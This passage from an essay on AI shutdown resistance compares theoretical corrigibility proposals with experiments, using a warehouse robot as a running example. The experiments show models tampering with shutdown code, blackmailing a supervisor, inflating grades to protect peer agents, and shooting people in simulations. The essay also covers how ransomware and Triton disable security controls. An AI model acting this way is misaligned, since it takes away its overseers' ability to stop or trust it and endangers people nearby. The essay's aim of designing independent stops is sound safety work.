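An indifferent robot also has no reason to look after its switch, so it may be willing to stop but unable to. Suppose that the receiver for the wireless stop uses enough battery power that the robot takes one fewer photograph per patrol. The robot gains a photograph by unplugging the receiver and loses nothing, so it unplugs it. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists wanting to preserve the switch as a separate requirement from not wanting to prevent or cause a press. *Human Control* (2023) likewise separates an AI's decision to obey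 from whether it and any other agents it has created actually shut down.

### Learning from interruptions

A robot can also learn to avoid being stopped without reasoning about the button. Suppose the warehouse robot learns by trial and error, and staff stop it whenever it enters the loading bay while lorries are reversing. It earns little reward there, so it learns to stay away, even at night when the bay is empty. It may also learn to avoid the employee who presses the button most often.

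In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong asked how to keep interruptions from distorting what an agent learns. An agent is safely interruptible, roughly, if it ends up behaving as it would have if nobody had interrupted it. They proved that some standard learning methods, including Q-learning, already have this property. Q-learning estimates an action's value using the best action available next, even if the agent takes a different one, so a forced stop doesn't lower the estimate. Sarsa, another method, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so it needs a small modification to be safely interruptible.

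This is useful for robots that learn as they work, and it has few drawbacks, but it removes only the motive to resist that comes from having been interrupted. A large model that has read about off switches can work out what a button does before anyone presses it.

### Wanting to be switched off

Soares and colleagues treat a shutdown score that is too high as a mistake. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson deliberately make being shut down the AI's only final goal, and people put obstacles in its way. In one of their examples, the shutdown button is in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, and people offer the AI access in return for work. If the AI secretly learns to hack, it opens the safe and switches itself off, so the goal acts as a tripwire for dangerous abilities. In another example, a robot works in a locked room with the button outside, so if it escapes, it shuts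 itself down.

Shutdown is an attractive goal because it is much easier to define than human flourishing and has a natural end. An AI told to make a thousand paperclips might keep recounting them forever in case it had made a mistake, but an AI that has shut down can't do anything more. Goldstein and Robinson admit that the goal has several weaknesses. An AI might come to value pressing the shutdown button rather than being off, and disable the button so that it could keep pressing it. One that expected to be switched on again might first set up defences to keep people from disabling it permanently while it was off.

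A shutdown-seeking design suits a sealed laboratory far better than a warehouse, because it depends on keeping the button out of the AI's reach, while an emergency stop has to be available at all times to anyone nearby. A shutdown-seeking robot could press its own stop button against a shelf as soon as it started work. If it couldn't reach the button, it could walk straight at someone who could, to make them press it. Soares and colleagues worried about this kind of deliberate harm.

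### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that accepts being stopped because the person pressing the button may know better. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or say what it plans to do and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off.

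Suppose the warehouse robot is about to enter an aisle to finish its round. With probability 0.6, this is worth +10 to the manager. Otherwise it is worth −10, because a team has just sealed the floor and the robot would ruin it. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot asks a manager who is always right, it enters only when it should, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Being stoppable is therefore worth 4 points more to the robot than acting at once, because the manager's decision gives it information it lacked.

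Now suppose that the manager makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. Asking is then worth 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10, which comes to 6 − 10*e*. The robot does better by asking as long as *e* is below 0.4. The more confident the robot is, the less error it will put up with:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking | Robot defers while *e* is below |
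|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 − 10*e* | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10*e* | 0.01 |

In each row, the robot defers only while the human is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. At a confidence of 0.99, it would not defer to a manager who makes two mistakes in a hundred decisions. The game also assumes that the robot loses no points by waiting. If it loses even 0.1 points, a robot with 0.99 confidence has no reason to ask anyone, however good their judgement.

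Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the human always chooses correctly, the robot never does worse by leaving its switch alone, and it does strictly better if it is unsure whether its plan is good or bad. If the robot is certain what the human wants, it has reason to leave the switch alone only if the human never makes a mistake. They also study people who make mistakes mostly when little is at stake, a more favorable assumption about the human than a fixed error rate. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

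Sometimes a robot should not defer to the person trying to shut it down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But the same reasoning would let the warehouse robot ignore a night cleaner whose judgment it considered poor, even though the cleaner may be the only person who can see that somebody is lying in the aisle.

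Soares and colleagues had already raised a deeper objection, that being unsure about a goal does not help if the goal is wrong. They imagine an AI that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, then resist anyone who tried to stop it handing out drugs. The robot in the off-switch game avoids this problem only if it treats a press of the button as evidence about what it should be trying to do and never becomes too sure of the answer. Since a robot that learns well becomes surer over time, it may become less willing to be stopped as it gets better at its job.

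### No preference about how long it runs

Thornley's own proposal drops the assumption that an agent can compare any two runs, and gives the agent preferences only between runs of the same length. The agent prefers a short patrol with 41 photographs to a short one with 40, and a long patrol with 100 to a long one with 99, but it has no preference between any short patrol and any long one.

This differs from the indifference that Armstrong had in mind. If a robot is indifferent between a short patrol and a long one, adding a single photograph to the long one makes the robot prefer it, which gives the robot a reason to resist shutdown. A robot that simply has no preference between the two patrols still has none after the photograph is added. It has no reason to avoid the technician, because it doesn't care about making its patrol longer, and it does care that the detour would leave it with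 fewer photographs for a patrol of any given length. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the two approaches in an agent that can block its shutdown, cause it or defer to a human, and whose preferences may have gaps of this kind.

Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026) trained agents along these lines in gridworlds, small games played on a board of squares. The agents collected coins and could make the game last longer by stepping on a particular square. The training reward encouraged them to choose at random between a short game and a long one, and to collect as many coins as they could in whichever they chose. They learned to do both almost perfectly.

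Thorstad objects that this imposes a high "safety tax", the performance that developers give up for safety. Suppose the warehouse robot can fetch a fresh battery halfway round, which lets it take 100 photographs per patrol instead of 40. An ordinary robot would fetch the battery every time, but one that chooses between the two lengths at random would average 70 photographs. If the fresh battery allowed 1,000 photographs, the average would be 520, and the owner would lose 480 per patrol. The score doesn't reflect this loss because it compares each run only with the best possible run of the same length. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues are aware of the problem.

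Designing a robot to have no preference about how long it runs can make it less useful, depending on who decides how long it runs. If staff change a warehouse robot's battery on a fixed schedule, the robot has no choice to make and the owner loses nothing. The owner loses more with a machine that has to keep itself going for months without help. Robots that can break pose another problem, because a fall down the stairs also ends a run. Unless the designer counts only a press of the shutdown button as the end of a run, a robot with no preference about how long it runs has no reason to avoid falling.

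Thorstad agrees that some safety taxes are worthwhile, like those people already accept for privacy and for reducing bias. He objects that developers may be accepting this one because they have misdiagnosed the problem. Whether they have depends on how often real systems resist shutdown, and why.

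## What experiments on language models and robots have found

Language models sometimes interfere with their own shutdown. Researchers have measured rates from zero to 97 per cent, depending on the model, the wording of its instructions and where in the prompt those instructions appear.

### Maths problems and a shutdown program

The largest study comes from Palisade Research, a US non-profit that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and published the results in 2026 as *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. As Thorstad explains, each model had to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would start a program to shut the model down. The model could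 run other commands on the same computer, so it could tamper with that program. The researchers scored a trial as resistance if the model still answered later problems.

Ukranews' *Grok is the most stubborn* reports that eight of the thirteen models prevented shutdown at least once in 1,000 attempts when the instructions did not mention it. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 usually allowed shutdown. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) prevented it 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

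Critics objected that the models might have misunderstood what the researchers wanted, so Palisade tried clearer instructions. An instruction in the user's message to allow the shutdown cut GPT-5's rate of resistance to 0 per cent and o3's to 2 per cent, but Grok 4's only to 72 per cent. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of trials when the researchers said the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent when they told it that this instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

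Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives a very different figure for Grok 4, a rise from 93 to 97 per cent under stricter wording. The position of the instruction probably explains the gap. Developers can put an instruction in the user's message or in the system prompt, the standing text that sets up a model before any user writes to it. BlueDot, an organisation that trains people in AI safety, points out in its write-up of a replication that models in Palisade's trials resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt. This is a problem for robots because a manufacturer would naturally put a rule about stopping in the system prompt, while the day's patrol orders would arrive as user messages.

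Developers have since replaced all thirteen models with newer ones, so these rates are a poor guide to how a robot bought today would behave. The study's finding that a change of wording can greatly affect the results is more durable.

### Conflicting orders or a wish to survive

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, published in 2025 by Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suggests that models may resist shutdown because their instructions are ambiguous, not because they are trying to preserve themselves. The user has given the model a job, and the shutdown would keep the model from finishing it. If the instructions don't say which order takes priority, the model has to infer it, and it often puts the job first.

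The team rebuilt Palisade's test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several versions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next step was the command that triggered the shutdown.

| What the instructions said about shutdown | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and this is how to comply | 100% |
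| The same, but a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7 per cent overstates how often the model resisted shutdown, because this test also failed it for trying to hand in its answers early or looking around before complying, which Palisade's test would not have counted as resistance. Sometimes the model did nothing, apparently because it thought that was how to accept a shutdown, so the clearer version also told it what to do. The clearer wording also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempts to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each.

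The researchers also read Gemini's written reasoning. The possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge came up in a third of the non-compliant runs without an advance warning and in 89 per cent of those with one. One reader objected that the warning had not been very ambiguous, since a person who agrees before a maths quiz to let someone take their pen does not then hide it. A member of the team replied that an escape room is a better comparison, because a player who hears that picking up the key will end the game may well assume that this is the real puzzle.

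A one-week project for BlueDot in December 2025 supports the DeepMind account. In 100 runs on Palisade's own code, with the instruction to allow shutdown in the system prompt, o4-mini got round the shutdown about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 23.4 per cent in Palisade's larger sample. With DeepMind's wording, the rate was zero. That wording changed the system prompt, the user's message and the framing of the questions, so it is unclear which change mattered.

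Palisade's own clearer wordings had not removed all resistance. The DeepMind team tried them in its version of the test and found that they worked less well than its own. The two groups therefore agree on most of the facts. Clear instructions help a great deal, but an instruction that looks clear to its author may not be clear enough. DeepMind's researchers don't rule out a mild preference for survival. They argue only that this test is too sensitive to wording to detect one. They see the danger as accidents in which neither the user nor the model intends any harm.

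Some readers of the DeepMind post thought that this missed the point. One argued that the models had still inferred that staying on would help them finish, as the instrumental argument predicts, and that explicit instructions had only outweighed this conclusion. Each new instruction would then correct one unwanted behaviour without changing the reasoning behind it. A member of the team replied that a goal the user sets is much less worrying than one the model carries from task to task, because the user can also set limits on it. The disagreement matters more for forecasts about future AI than for a warehouse, where a robot ordered to finish its round faces the same conflict whenever someone tells it to stop.

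If a model resists shutdown because it is confused, better instructions are an easy fix, but they may not work if training has given the model a goal of its own. Researchers could test this by training a model to pursue a goal and then telling it to shut down. A member of DeepMind's team expected more resistance in such a test.

Another reader cited a test by Anthropic as evidence that models may resist even when nobody has given them a specific goal. Thorstad describes one version, in which Claude 4 could read fictional emails and infer from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The scenario is contrived, but it shows a form of resistance that the maths test could not detect. The model put pressure on the supervisor instead of interfering with the program, and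 a working shutdown button doesn't help if the person in charge of it is afraid to press it.

### How much the maths test proves

Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but he has four reservations about drawing large conclusions from Palisade's results:

- No model in the test could have caused a catastrophe, or any significant harm, by carrying on.
- It was a single study of a single task.
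- The problem lay largely with Grok 4, which already had a reputation for unusual safety risks. The results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.
- Further clarification of the instructions, as in DeepMind's version, removed the behaviour.

The lack of harm matters less for a warehouse robot, which typically becomes dangerous by continuing a harmless job while somebody is in the way. BlueDot's replication used the same task, so it doesn't resolve the objection that only one task was tested, but later experiments on other tasks do.

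The points about Grok 4 and clarification are strong only when someone has already given the right instruction. Without one, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4 did. Clarification helps a developer who can test a wording thousands of times before release much more than it helps a shift manager who types the robot's orders in the morning.

### A robot dog and a red button

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, Palisade Research then tried the experiment with a robot dog that had the job of patrolling a room. A language model saw the room through the dog's camera and sent it movement commands. Pressing a big red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the robot down at its next action. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by changing the robot's shutdown code. This happened in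 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation.

Ten trials are too few to pin down a rate. A standard method is to ask which true rates, *p*, would make 3 out of 10 an unsurprising result. The observed rate of 0.30 should lie within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, where the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/10). The limits come out as follows:

- If *p* is 0.11, the standard error is 0.099, and 1.96 times that is 0.19, which is just enough to reach 0.30.
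- If *p* is 0.60, the standard error is 0.155, and 1.96 times that is 0.30, which again just reaches 0.30.

The real robot's true rate of resistance could therefore be anywhere from about 11 to 60 per cent, and the simulated dog's from about 42 to 62 per cent. The results do not clearly show that the real robot resisted less often than the simulated one. If the real robot's true rate were 52 per cent, it would still interfere in three or fewer of ten trials about one time in seven.

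The red button looked like an emergency stop, but software read it, as in the warehouse robot's path (b). The model could alter that software, and it had a chance to do so after seeing the button pressed because the shutdown took effect only at the robot's next action. On the hardwired path (c), rewriting the robot's code would not have kept the legs moving. The trial is therefore evidence only about software stops. It shows that a language model with access to a robot's stop software may disable it, and that a red button on the wall offers no protection in that case.

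In simulation, explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the interference but did not eliminate it. DeepMind's explanation may still apply, because the robot dog also had a job that shutdown would interrupt. A model could easily mistake a large labelled button in an otherwise ordinary room for part of a puzzle.

### Models that protect other models

A robot's shutdown may also depend on another AI system, such as one that reviews the robot's work and reports faults to a manager. In a spring 2026 study, Yujin Potter, Nicholas Crispino and colleagues tested whether such a supervisor would protect the system it supervised, a behavior they call peer-preservation. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) lists seven models in the study, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, all of which protected other models at significant rates.

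In one scenario in *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, a model summarised and graded a year of another agent's financial results. The results were consistently poor, so an honest grade would have led to that agent's shutdown. In other scenarios, the model had access to the settings that enforced the shutdown, or had to clear a server that held the other agent's files. Some models inflated the grade, switched off the enforcement or moved the files to safety. They did so more often when a record of past collaboration showed that the other agent had been cooperative. Some Claude models openly refused the task because they considered the shutdown unethical.

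The replication used 50 trials per condition on five of the models and confirmed the general pattern. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. When Potter and colleagues reran Gemini 3 Flash with their original set-up, they couldn't reproduce their published values either, possibly because Google had changed the model without changing its name. A warehouse that rents its robot's model from a data centre has the same problem, since the model may change after a shutdown test and the results may no longer apply.

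In the replication, models protected a human employee who faced dismissal about as much as an AI agent that faced shutdown. They showed no special loyalty to other AIs, so headlines about AI solidarity go further than the evidence. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) quotes Peter Wallich, a researcher at the Constellation Institute, who prefers the view that "models are just doing weird things". Others suspect that the models are imitating how people treat their colleagues.

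Confusion is a weaker explanation here than in the maths test. When Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, misbehaved, its written reasoning acknowledged that the action conflicted with its instructions and then justified it in about 99 per cent of cases, though another model did the labelling, so the exact figure is uncertain. Whatever the cause, a misleadingly positive report can defeat every kind of stop, because the manager has no reason to press the button if the AI monitoring the warehouse robot hides a fault in the robot's legs.

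### Newer models

Biyani and colleagues ran 63,000 shutdown tests on seven models from 2026 and found much lower failure rates than Palisade had. The models failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of tests based on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent of those based on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent of those based on recordings of real developers at work. In these tests, the models could check whether a request came from the trusted operator, but a smaller set of runs left out this check. The table shows the results for the command-line tasks and how often each model obeyed a forged request that the researchers hid in a file.

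| Model | Failed to stop, check available | Failed to stop, no check | Forged requests obeyed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Fable 5, an Anthropic model, always stopped when it could verify the request, but failed to stop almost a quarter of the time when it couldn't. It obeyed only one forged request, so much of the apparent resistance in the tests without verification may be reasonable suspicion of unsigned messages. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for almost anyone. A spoken "stop" in a warehouse has no signature, so a robot that relies on its model to judge the speaker will probably either ignore some genuine requests or obey some forged ones.

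The timing of the request also mattered, but its effect varied. On the programming tasks, DeepSeek's failures rose from 1.6 per cent near the start of a session to 6.1 per cent near the end, when objections that the work was nearly finished became more common. On the command-line tasks, Qwen's failures fell from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent as its responses showed less suspicion of the requests. A robot that passes a shutdown test at the start of its patrol may therefore behave differently when the patrol is nearly complete.

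Grok 4.6's 0.4 per cent can't be compared directly with Grok 4's 93 per cent because the tests were too different. Palisade's models could tamper with a working shutdown program. In the test by Biyani and colleagues, models only had to answer a request, and the researchers blocked any command that a model tried to run instead. The models were also pursuing goals that a user had just given them, so the results are no evidence about goals acquired in training.

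Other recent work is less encouraging. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026) reports that Stuttgart researcher Thilo Hagendorff and his team found that 38 per cent of AI agents sabotaged their own shutdown. The agents used emotional language and spoke of murder. This is weak evidence of a wish to live, since models learn from human texts, in which people facing death often talk that way. The sabotage is more worrying, and suggests that agents that rarely refuse requests can still tamper often.

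*SurvAIval* (2026), a test of self-preservation in AI agents that use software tools, records separately whether an agent argues openly for staying on, delays, misleads people covertly or interferes with the shutdown mechanism. It also records whether the shutdown eventually happens, because an agent can object and still comply, or stall until nobody can stop it in time. Palisade's maths test looked only for interference, and Biyani and colleagues could also detect delay, but neither would have caught a robot that filed a false report about its condition.

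Models increasingly notice when someone is testing them, which is a further problem for all of these tests. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The average estimate was 0.98 for the command-line tasks and 0.79 for the recordings of real work. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model's internal activity suggested that it regarded the situation as a test and let this affect a substantial choice, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little indication of whether this makes the model behave better or worse.

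Suspecting a test could make a model either less or more likely to resist shutdown. A model may comply to make a good impression, and would then resist more often in a real warehouse. But a model that takes the shutdown for a puzzle, as Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have done, may resist only because it thinks nothing real is at stake. Replaying records of ordinary robot patrols, as Biyani and colleagues did with developers' sessions, would reduce the problem but not remove it.

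Experiments that put current models in charge of robots are still rare. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) gave models control of a simulated delivery robot that carried a gun, with orders only to deliver a package. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the warehouse entrance, then continued the delivery. In 20 of 30 runs of another scene, Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a worker. Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Astra 6.2 never shot anyone. Nobody asked these robots to shut down, so the experiment did not measure shutdown resistance. But GPT-5.6-Sol had one of the best records in the tests by Biyani and colleagues, and a buyer who had seen only that record would not have expected a GPT-5.6 model to shoot someone who was blocking an entrance.

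## The antivirus analogy and whether the switch is out of the machine's reach

The language model in Palisade's robot-dog trial prevented its shutdown by changing code on a computer that it had access to. Antivirus software has the same weakness, which suggests an argument against software kill switches in general:

1. Antivirus software runs on the computer it protects.
2. An intruder with enough privileges on that computer can turn the software off, and often does so before anything else.
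3. A software kill switch stands in the same relation to the AI that it has to stop.
4. So a capable AI could turn off its kill switch.

A user's privileges determine which files and programs they can change. The argument applies to only some of the warehouse robot's four stops, depending on what the AI can reach.

### How often intruders switch off security software

The first premise is broadly true. Modern security products, known as endpoint detection and response (EDR), report to a central service, but the part that blocks an attack usually runs on the machine under attack.

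Most of the evidence for the second premise comes from ransomware, in which criminals encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment to restore them. *EDR killers explained*, from the Slovak security company ESET, reports that attackers usually gain high privileges, then disable the security software, and only then start encrypting. Encryption is conspicuous because it changes many files quickly, so criminals find it easier to disable the security software than to hide from it. ESET counts almost 90 tools in active use for disabling security software.

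Attackers removed security software in 48 per cent of the ransomware cases that Cisco Talos investigators handled in 2024, according to the company's *2024 Year in Review* (2025). They tried and failed in 4 per cent of cases and did not try in 31 per cent. The investigators could not tell what happened in the other 17 per cent. Among attempts with a known outcome, the success rate was therefore 92 per cent (48/52). Even if every undetermined case was a failed attempt, the rate would still be 70 per cent (48/69).

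The practice is less common among intrusions as a whole. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a report by Google's incident-response company Mandiant, covers investigations in 2025. Attackers disabled or modified security tools in 10.2 per cent of them and impaired defences of some kind, including by tampering with firewalls and logs, in 16.5 per cent. Spies want to stay unnoticed for months, so they have less reason to disable anything. Mandiant describes some who work from network devices that nobody monitors.

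Both companies see only the victims who called for help, so their figures probably leave out many attacks that security software stopped at once. Still, ransomware groups clearly treat the step as routine. In July 2026 the security firm Halcyon called it standard practice among the leading groups, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Groups Increasingly Deploy EDR Kill Techniques* (2026). *What happens when security tools go dark before the ransomware* (2026) describes a China-linked group that disarmed 40 machines at a critical infrastructure operator in only two hours.

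MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. In April 2026 it made "defense impairment" a separate category (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). An older entry, *Impair Defenses* (2020), lists preventing a system from shutting down as one example, so security researchers already count one form of shutdown resistance as an attack on defences.

Some attackers didn't need to disable the victim's security software. Cisco Talos saw many cases in which the victim had left it in a mode that alerts an administrator but blocks nothing. Robot owners can make the same mistake, for example by never setting up Spot's optional keep-alive rules.

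### How defenders responded

Tamper protection makes security software harder to switch off, even for someone with an administrator's account, but MITRE notes that attackers can bypass it. According to MITRE's *Exploitation for Defense Impairment* (2026), preventive controls can't easily stop an attacker who exploits a flaw to disable defences. ESET's *The EDR Killer Ecosystem 2026* (2026) calls blocking known weak components "not a silver bullet" and advises defenders to catch the intruder before the attack reaches the core of the operating system.

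Defenders can also monitor security software from another machine. Hinton (2026), in *Ransomware Crews Switch Off Security Tools Before They Encrypt, Acronis Finds*, reports that the security company Acronis warns that a disabled control may be unable to report that it is off. Acronis advises defenders to monitor independently for programs that have stopped reporting, which is the principle of the keep-alive signal. Cisco Talos' *From the field to the report and back again* suggests checking whether security software raises an alert when somebody disables it. The warehouse could run the same check on path (b) by switching off the program that reads the stop button and timing how long it takes anyone to notice. Without an alert, staff might not find out until they press the button and the robot fails to stop.

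Many computers have a deeper check anchored in hardware. At start-up, they use keys stored in a chip to verify their software, and they refuse to load an operating system that someone has altered. This check can miss changes to a program that is already running, and it protects only the layers it covers. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes intruders who attack the hypervisor, the software that runs a whole group of virtual computers, and so bypass the defences inside each one.

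Whoever controls a lower layer of a computer can usually overrule the layers above it. Moving a safeguard down a layer therefore gives a defender some protection, but there is often more software below it. A robot is different because its lowest layer is motors that need current.

### Where the analogy fails

The third premise holds for path (b) only if the AI has, or can get, the necessary privileges. If the warehouse robot accepts only destinations and requests for photographs from the server that runs its model, the model has no ordinary means of editing the program that reads the button. The model in the robot-dog trial had such means. Running the AI and the stop on separate computers helps only if the connection between them restricts the AI to a few kinds of request.

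Such limits can fail. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that AI agents from OpenAI escaped their intended controls in 2026 and together compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents that break into off-limits systems are much closer to the intruder in the analogy than a model that uses permissions its owner gave it.

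Engineers can put even a software stop beyond the AI's ordinary reach. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that blocks the credentials an AI agent needs. The company claims that the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Acronis similarly advises keeping an agent's restrictions outside the model, so that a changed prompt can't widen its authority. If the warehouse revoked the model's credentials, the robot would stop accepting its commands and would halt once the last one expired. This is a reasonable defence against a misbehaving model on a server, but it relies on the robot's own software to reject the model's commands and enforce the expiry.

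The analogy fails completely where path (c) acts. Once safe torque off has blocked the pulses to the motors, the AI has no program left to alter. Antivirus software has no equivalent, because it has to leave the computer running while it removes the threat.

The aims of human intruders also limit what we can learn from the security figures. Criminals disable security software to get a ransom, and the 48 per cent in Cisco Talos' report partly reflects how often they thought it was worth doing. It does not measure how often an AI would want to disable a stop. The success rate of the attempts is more relevant because it measures how well software defences hold up against a capable opponent, and an AI with the same skills and access would face the same defences.

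The analogy understates the problem in one respect, because a robot, unlike ransomware, can move behind steel racking. Both can also work through people. Voice phishing, in which a caller tricks staff into giving access, began 11 per cent of the intrusions in Mandiant's 2025 data, so attackers already commonly talk their way past defences. A model that can speak to warehouse staff might persuade a technician that the alarm was false. The AI therefore must not be able to defeat the stop through software, by moving or by persuading people.

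### Triton and the safety controllers

The safety controller, which often runs its own software, is the part of path (c) that an AI is most likely to reach. In 2017, intruders used malware now known as Triton to reach the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia.

Their target was the plant's safety instrumented system, which monitors operating conditions and can raise an alarm, restore a safe state or shut the process down when conditions become hazardous (Trend Micro, *TRITON Wielding Its Trident*). It has the same role in the plant as the safety controller in the robot. According to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022), the intruders had been in the company's office network for at least a year before they gained access to the safety system. They moved from the office network into the network that runs the plant and tried to reprogram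 the safety controllers, a Schneider Electric product called Triconex. If they had succeeded, the controllers could have let the plant keep running in dangerous conditions.

The attack came to light because a controller failed safe, shutting down the process it was guarding when a check of its code failed. *The inside story of the world's most dangerous malware* (E&E News, 2019) dates the shutdown to 7.43 pm on 4 August 2017. Two emergency systems took part of the plant offline, while the engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. Jeffries and colleagues report that the people who supported the safety system did not at first recognise an attack, and that the company called in security specialists only after repeated failures. E&E News names the plant as Petro Rabigh on the Red Sea coast, but Jeffries and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had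 confidently identified the victim. The US government blamed a Russian research institute and charged one of its programmers.

Network separation and a physical key on each controller should have kept the intruders out. Safety controllers are traditionally independent of everything else in a plant, but this plant had connected them to its operations network. Fox Business' *Hack at Saudi Petrochemical Plant Compromised a Safety Shut-Off System* reports that, according to Schneider, an engineering workstation can reprogram the device when the key switch on its front is set to "program". Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* cites an analysis by the security firm Dragos that found the switch in that position during the attack. The podcast Darknet Diaries adds that someone had left six controllers that way. Its presenter blames laziness, since the walk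 from the control room to the controllers took ten minutes.

Malware could not have turned those keys. The barrier failed because it was a nuisance to use properly, and the warehouse could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose the robot's safety controller accepts new settings only while a technician holds down a switch behind a locked panel. If the panel is awkward to open and the settings need changing every week, somebody will eventually tape the switch down. Jeffries and colleagues recommend an alarm that sounds whenever a safety controller enters programming mode. They also point out that relay-based logic, which uses electrically operated switches instead of a program, carries less risk of cyberattack.

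Triton shows that a skilled attacker can reach a programmable safety controller on a shared network. It is not evidence against a hardwired stop. The controller's own check defeated the malware in that attack, but the check may not always be enough, because researchers later confirmed in test environments that Triton could do what its makers intended.

### How independent each stop is

A stop is independent if the AI cannot alter it through software, movement or people. None of the warehouse robot's four stops fully meets this standard, but they fall short by very different amounts. They are graded here on the worst case, in which the AI model is trying to stay on and has every password for the robot's main computer.

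| Path | By software | By movement | Through people | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Asking the AI model | Ignores the request | Walks out of earshot | Argues, or pretends to comply | None |
| (b) Button read by the robot's software | Disables the program that reads it | Keeps a button on its body out of reach | Persuades staff not to press | Weak |
| (c) Wireless stop and safety controller | Changes the controller's settings, if the network allows it | Leaves radio range, if the robot keeps running without a signal | Persuades staff not to press, or to unlock the controller | Strong if both gaps are closed |
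| (d) Disconnecting the battery | Nothing to alter | Keeps away from the technician | Persuades the technician to wait | Strong only within arm's reach |

Path (a) would fail this test even with no passwords, because the model itself is the switch. Path (b) is harder to judge from experience. It may pass every monthly check for years because nothing has opposed it, and still fail the first time something does. A good record against accidents is therefore little evidence that it is independent, just as years without an intrusion don't show that antivirus software can withstand one.

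The warehouse operator can close both gaps in path (c) when buying the robot, by requiring a safety controller whose settings nobody can change without physical access and a receiver that cuts torque when it loses the radio signal. The robot will then stop if it walks behind the racking and loses the signal, so the AI gains nothing by going there to avoid the button. Outsiders may still attack the radio link.

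Path (d) is the most effective stop against software resistance but works poorly against a robot that can move, so the stops shouldn't be ranked simply by how deep in the machine they act. The two hardware stops work well together because the remote brings the robot down from a distance and the technician can then walk up and remove the battery, which also prevents anything from switching the motors back on later.

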